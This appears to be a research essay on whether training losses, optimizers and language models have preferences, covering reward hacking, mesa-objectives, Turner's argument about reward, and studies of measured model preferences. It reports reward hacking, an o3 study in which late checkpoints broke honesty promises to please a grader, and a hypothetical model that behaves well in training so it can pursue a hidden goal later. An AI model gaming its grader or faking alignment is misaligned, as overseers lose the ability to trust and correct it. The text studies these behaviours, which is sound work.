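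On Dennett's view, having preferences is a matter of degree. A thermostat is a very simple case. One can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but little in the mechanism connects these descriptions to rooms or heat. The same switch, wired differently, could control something else. As a device gains more ways to detect its surroundings and act on them, fewer descriptions fit it, and saying what it wants becomes more informative.

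In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky borrows Dennett's term "intentional stance" for describing a system by its target. He thinks a mind powerful enough to predict a person mechanically might not need the stance. Dennett thinks such a mind would still miss something. In his example, Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and throat during a telephone order would fail to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The order is a pattern in what people do, and Dennett considers such patterns real.

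Dennett's position also conflicts with Altair's idea that a preference is something an agent represents. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a programmer who said of a rival chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful, since an opponent could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But no line of the program contained that rule, and the tendency came from many parts working together. The program preferred early queen moves if a preference only has to be a reliable guide to what the program will do, but not if a preference has to be represented.

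Dennett's intentional stance explains why people readily describe chess programs by what they want and rocks by how they fall, but it is less helpful with the gambler and the sorting machine. On the 255 menus of coin results, "it wants heads" predicts the choices of both equally well, and "it returns the results with the most heads" works just as well for the machine. The intentional description becomes more useful for the gambler only across a wider range of situations, so Dennett and the behaviourist who offers more menus rely on the same evidence.

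### Six systems compared

We compare six systems that move up an ordering. For each, we ask who or what holds the ordering, whether anything in the system represents it, whether that representation produces the behaviour, and whether the ordering extends to uncertain prospects.

| System | Holder of the ordering | Does the system represent it? | Does the representation produce the behaviour? | Does it cover uncertain prospects? |
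|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | An observer | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Its user and its dial | Only a target temperature | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | An observer | No | No | No |
| Gradient descent | A formula in the program | Yes | Yes, through its slope | Not by itself |
| Chess program | Its scoring rule | Yes | Yes | Only if the gaps between scores matter |
| Person | The person | Partly | Often, together with beliefs | Yes, but not always consistently |

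A thermostat is a simple mechanism that represents a target. Suppose the dial is at 20° and the heater comes on below that temperature. Turning the dial to 22° changes what the heater does, so the setting produces the behaviour. But with the dial at 20°, the thermostat leaves the heater off at both 21° and 25°, though its user may much prefer 21°. The ordering "closer to 20° is better" belongs to the user, because the mechanism distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough". If the user moved away and left the heating on, the thermostat would keep the room at a temperature that perhaps nobody wanted.

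Natural selection does not represent fitness anywhere. DNA contains the results of past selection, but no ranking of types. Selection can still affect risky types differently from safe ones. Suppose every member of one type of plant leaves two descendants each year, while every member of another leaves one in dry years and three in wet years. If dry and wet years alternate, the first type multiplies by four every two years and the second only by three, although both average two descendants a year. The first type takes over as if something had preferred the safe option, but nothing compared the two prospects beforehand.

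Gradient descent and the chess program both contain a formula that affects what they do, but gradient descent uses the slope at its current state and never compares alternative prospects. Its loss is often an average over examples, which has the same mathematical form as an expected value, but the programmer chose that average and the algorithm follows its slope.

A chess program compares alternatives, but if it always plays the move that leads to the best score, it needs only a ranking, and cubing all its scores would not change its moves. A backgammon program also has to allow for the dice. If it averages its scores over possible rolls, the gaps between scores matter, and cubing them could change its moves. By the fourth test, then, a backgammon program comes closer to having a utility function than a chess program of the same design, but it would be odd to conclude that it cares more about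 winning.

People do not do best on every test of whether an ordering is a preference. Many of a person's preferences may not exist as a ranking until someone asks, and people's choices between gambles like those of Allais often fit no utility function. The person stands out in this comparison because their preferences are connected to their beliefs. Someone who wants to stay awake will choose something else if they learn that the coffee is decaffeinated, even though what they want has not changed. A thermostat with a lit match under its sensor turns the heating off in a freezing room and has no way to detect the mistake.

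The accounts of preference differ on which orderings count as preferences. If an ordering only has to be represented and to produce behaviour, the thermostat nearly qualifies and gradient descent does. Altair's phrase excludes both because it also requires a mind, but Altair does not define "mind". Functionalists have a good case for including the chess program, which has states that represent the board as well as scores that select its moves. Behaviourists can include anything that selects from menus. Hausman's account of human preferences applies only to the person.

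None of these accounts implies that the ball or natural selection has preferences. Even behaviourism, the least demanding of them, requires something that chooses among options, and a ball on a slope has none. If we called its possible paths options and its actual path a choice, every event would be a choice, and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

### Is gradient descent an agent?

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair said that agents need a utility function and that gradient descent does not. A reader asked whether gradient descent might still be an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), which defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Gradient descent "acts" by changing a model's parameters, and it would change them differently if the changes had different effects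 on the loss.

Whether gradient descent passes this test depends on where the effects change. Starting at x = 1, with the loss (x² − 2)² and a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves to 1.2. If the loss is (x² − 3)² instead, the slope at 1 is twice as steep, and it moves to 1.4. Changing how x affects the loss therefore changes the action here, as the reader suggested.

But suppose a fault reverses every step after the program has calculated it. The program still calculates a move of 0.2 to the right, but the estimate goes to 0.8 and the loss rises from 1 to about 1.85. The program does not correct for this and keeps calculating slopes as though its steps worked normally, so the estimate approaches 0, where the loss is 4.

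The (1+1) evolution strategy would still work despite this fault, because it measures the loss where each random step ends. Its steps are as likely to go left as right, so reversing them does not affect its performance. By this version of the test, a search that uses only comparisons is more like an agent than one that uses slopes. The test therefore measures how a process gets information about the effects of its actions, which is useful to know but does not correspond closely to what most people mean by an agent.

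Altair replied that the reader's suggestion made sense under that definition, but that calling gradient descent an agent seemed "pretty off" from ordinary usage. Another participant asked for a mathematical definition of "agent" under which gradient descent has no utility function, since one can always invent a trivial utility function to fit a system. This participant suggested counting only utility functions that never become indifferent among all the futures still possible. This condition would rule out treating a table as wanting to sit where it is. The participant thought it would also rule out any utility function that depends only on a model's weights, because such a function would become indifferent after a finite time.

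The suggestion excludes too much, which is the opposite problem from the test about effects. A chess program that ranks futures only by the result of the current game becomes indifferent to all of them when the game ends, and so does a person whose only goal was to finish a crossword, once it is finished. The participant also admitted that the suggestion did not specify which physical mechanism the ordering should come from. Without that, one could assign almost anything, including the table, a utility function under which it never becomes indifferent.

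Altair and the first reader could agree on everything gradient descent does and still use "agent" differently. The program finds √2 the same way under either usage, but the usage affects what one may infer from the word. Someone who calls gradient descent an agent because it responds to the slope of a loss has not yet shown that it has beliefs, compares uncertain prospects, or would notice if its steps went the wrong way.

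## Does a training loss express its designer's preferences or the model's?

Gradient descent reduces a loss, but there is no clear reason to think it has preferences. The trained model and the person who chose the loss are better candidates.

### Losses chosen for convenience

Designers often choose a loss because it is easy to minimize. Suppose a designer wants a network to label photographs as cats or dogs and cares only about how many labels are correct. Gradient descent cannot use the number of correct labels as its loss, because a small change to the weights usually changes no labels, so the slope is almost always zero. The usual substitute, or surrogate loss, is the log loss, which is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. It changes smoothly with the weights.

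Here are the probabilities that two classifiers give to the correct label for each of three photographs. Each classifier picks the label with a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Correct | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.31 |

The log loss ranks B higher, but a designer who wants correct labels prefers A. Ranking by mean log loss is the same as ranking by the product of the three probabilities, which is 0.216 for A and about 0.392 for B. B's two confident answers outweigh its mistake. This ranking would suit a designer who planned to use the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which photographs a person should check.

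The log loss is still a sensible choice for a designer who wants correct labels. When a model picks the wrong label, it has given the correct one a probability of at most 0.5, so each mistake adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. The share of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the mean log loss divided by 0.69. This upper limit is 74% for A and 45% for B, and it falls to zero as the loss does. The designer prefers training with the log loss to training with the number of correct labels, but this preference between methods does not commit the designer to ranking B above A.

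Even a formula meant to express what its author wants can mix ends with means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, which give higher numbers to better behaviour, often combine people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for vacuuming, because vacuuming usually makes a house cleaner. The robot could then get more reward by vacuuming a spotless carpet all day than by washing the dishes.

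### When one reward can stand in for another

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in some environment and receives numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can replace the true reward function with a substitute, or proxy, that never reverses its ranking of policies. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

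J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If there are no such policies, the reward functions are unhackable. Unhackable functions may still differ, because one can tie policies that the other separates.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. It applies to the set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state, including those that choose at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them ranks all the policies equally. The same is true of any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations on it, so a designer can't avoid the result by considering only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

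Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, there are eight policies. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen, never ranks two of these policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

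The proxy that omits only the kitchen also fails once the robot can act at random.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Always clean the attic, and clean the bedroom half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

We can see why random policies make such a difference by treating each policy as a point whose three coordinates are its chances of cleaning each room. The fixed lists are the eight corners of a cube, and the random policies fill its inside. Policies that tie under the true reward lie on a flat plane, and so do policies that tie under the proxy. If the two planes through a point inside the cube are tilted relative to each other, some nearby policies are better than the one at that point under one reward and worse under the other. The general proof uses the same geometry, with coordinates for how often a policy is expected to take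 each action in each state.

A designer has more freedom when the set of policies is finite. Unless all the policies take each action in each state equally often, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without making them all tie. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the original reward function toward one that reverses some comparison between policies, and stopping when a comparison first becomes a tie.

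Skalse and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) both point out that the definition is strict. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy ranks that policy too low. But Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and others in which training on handmade proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

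### Language models trained on people's rankings

Some losses, such as those for training language models on people's comparisons of answers, are supposed to pass on people's rankings directly. A language model gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. One training method fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this second stage with a loss that has a slope and needs only the existing pairs. For each pair, the loss is

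−ln σ(β ln(r/r₀)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Here r is the model's probability for the preferred answer divided by its probability for the rejected one, and r₀ is the same ratio before training, in what researchers call the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

This loss can fall considerably without correcting a ranking. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces this to twice as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model still ranks the answers wrongly. The loss can also stay at 0.69 when the ranking is right, as it does if the reference model already makes the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one and training does not change that ratio.

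*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measures how often existing language models trained on people's preferences give the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of several standard datasets, most of the models ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly.

Perfect training would not always reach 100%. If a share α of people prefer one answer, minimizing the loss perfectly gives r = r₀ × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where r and r₀ are the ratios of that answer's probability to its rival's under the trained and reference models. If 80% of people prefer an answer that the reference model makes 100 times less likely than its rival, perfect training still leaves it 25 times less likely when β = 1, but makes it about 10,000 times more likely when β = 0.1.

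Most of the errors that Chen and colleagues found arose instead because real training fell far short of this ideal. On one dataset, the model Zephyr ranked 42% of the pairs correctly, while perfect training would typically have achieved 99%. Adjusted for answer length, the figures were 54% and 98%. Across the four models in this comparison, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. Chen and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

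Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. People tend to prefer longer answers, and a longer text usually has a lower probability because it contains more words. Users also read the answers a model writes, which may be unlike either answer in a pair. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with how much people liked the model's own answers, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference model. The experiments used small open models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

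The probability a model assigns to an output is also a poor guide to what the model prefers, if it prefers anything. A language model may give a sentence a high probability only because people often write such sentences.

### The training objective and the learned objective

A training loss ranks settings of a model's weights. A model's preferences would rank outcomes in the world, such as a kitchen being clean or dirty. Log loss can rank one image classifier above another, but neither classifier contains that comparison. Each only takes a photograph and returns two probabilities. Inferring a model's preferences from its loss therefore requires an account of what training puts into the model.

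*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for. The loss or reward used in training is the base objective. Training may produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which the paper defines as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls this internal objective the mesa-objective. It also defines a behavioural objective, which an observer infers from what the system does. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, just as some made-up ordering fits any process.

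Suppose a designer trains an agent to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door. If all the doors in training are red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a red chair, the first goes to a door and the second goes to the chair. The reward cannot correct the second agent after training, because a trained agent's actions no longer depend on it.

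*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right instead. Hubinger and colleagues compare such cases to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy.

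One objection is that many trained models may have no internal search or explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues agree that image classifiers generally do not optimize anything, and admit that it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent goal, or whether search is enough. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) requires neither search nor an explicit objective. It calls a pattern in a model a motivation if the pattern favours actions that the model predicts will lead to some result. It uses motivations to predict behaviour, without assuming that the model contains a matching mechanism. This definition covers more systems, but a motivation in this sense is closer to a behavioural objective than to a mesa-objective.

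Finding a mesa-objective inside a model is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who train classifiers on a model's internal activity to tell whether it was trained with frequent or rare feedback, and take rare feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Even a perfect classifier of this kind might reveal only a fact about the base objective, because an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could have received exactly the same feedback.

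### Does reward become the goal?

It might seem that a system trained to get reward must want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this does not follow. In the simplest version of the methods that Turner has in mind, called policy-gradient methods, each action changes the weights θ by

ηR∇ln p,

where η is the step size, R is the reward and p is the probability that the policy gave to the action. Suppose a robot has one weight, θ = 0, and picks up trash with probability σ(θ) = 0.5. It picks some up, and a person presses a button that gives a reward of 1. The slope of ln p is 0.5, so with η = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The reward appears only as a multiplier in the update. The robot has become more likely to pick up trash, but nothing in it represents reward or the button.

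A more capable robot might later learn what the button does. In Turner's account, training has so far strengthened the patterns that were active when the robot earned its rewards, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot has not been acting to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive. The robot might also predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would come to press the button more and pick up trash less. If it aims to put trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

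Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward in training, as the red doors did. Turner also argues that reward functions should not be read as utility functions, because their role is to change the system, not to measure how good outcomes are.

The argument depends on the training method, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Value iteration stores an estimate of future reward for each state and picks the actions with the best estimates, so a system that works this way does represent reward and use it to choose. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) records Gwern's objection to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's reply to such cases is that the theorems guaranteeing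 the best policy assume far more exploration than is feasible for real systems, since a robot that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Language models have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already be able to reason about what a grader rewards, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner had not analysed this case in 2022, but now sees it as a reason to think that models might pursue reward directly. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes this more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly every task, whereas a habit such as picking up trash helps with only one.

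Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might have disbelieved statements in a prompt or recognized a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

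| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader thus had a much larger effect late in training. Højmark and colleagues also found an upward trend in an average over 14 coding tests, while the models' tendency to side with users over developers, or the reverse, changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

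These results count against confident predictions that language models will ignore reward. The late version of o3 usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is close to what Turner means by a reward optimizer. But the measure does not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to get something else. It also provides little evidence about released models, which go through safety training.

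The reward a model earns is not enough to identify its motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of system that could all earn the highest reward in training. One seeks reward or something close to it. Another has a long-term goal and behaves well in training so it can pursue that goal later. The third has a set of narrow habits that together happen to fit the training tasks. If the reward has flaws, a model with the motives its designer intended may earn less than any of them. Which kind develops also depends on what the model had already learned and which behaviours it happens to try. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the original essay leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

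### Measured preferences of language models

One can also ignore the training loss and ask a model what it would choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies at random around a mean μ with variance s², and the probability of choosing x over y is

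Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(sₓ² + sᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by coin toss. The larger models' choices between gambles also came closer to expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, though its answer to a direct question might contradict this.

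Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems of their own. They do not equate these values with the training objective, and they warn against confusing a language model's values with the reward model that developers use to train it.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that each model has one ranking. They had seven open models compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged jokes, chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, and compared the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies were too common to be random noise around a single ranking, even when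 the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from millions of authors with different values. Its combined choices can then form cycles, as majority votes can. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the dilemmas about the car, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

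The challenge to Mazeika and colleagues is weaker than it first appears, because its main test assumes that the noise is equally large for every item, while they let the variance differ between outcomes. With equal noise, if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x must beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. With unequal variances, this need not hold. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5. Then x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 84% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time, although a single ranking produced all three figures. A full cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence, because no single set of means can produce it.

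Several rankings also probably don't always reflect several sets of values. Two of the models needed about three rankings for the populations of American cities, even though that question has a correct answer. They may have drawn on different clues to a city's size. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had such rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

Other studies find that choices can be consistent without influencing behaviour much. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of new choices correctly, but none of the models reliably produced better work when offered an outcome it had ranked highly as a reward. A person who prefers one outcome to another will usually make some effort to bring it about, so these rankings lack a connection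 to action that most accounts of preference require.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined models' actual choices instead of their answers about hypothetical outcomes, and again found that more capable models were more consistent. It also reports that another study of actual choices found only moderate consistency, and that models' behaviour often differs from the values they describe. These findings are compatible because consistency can rise with capability and still be far from complete.

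The design of a language model does not guarantee consistent choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may favour one label over another even when both stand for the same option, so researchers have to test for such effects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using consistency tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. The research so far supports describing many models' stated choices with one or a few rankings, but does not settle whether those rankings are preferences.

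It is also unclear whether "the model's preferences" would belong to the model or to a character it portrays. The AI company Anthropic suggested in 2026 that a language model is best understood as an author who can portray many characters, and that the assistant people talk to is one of them. On this view, a survey of the assistant's choices measures one character's ranking of outcomes, and a different prompt could produce a character with the opposite ranking. Both characters would come from the same weights, which were trained on a single loss.
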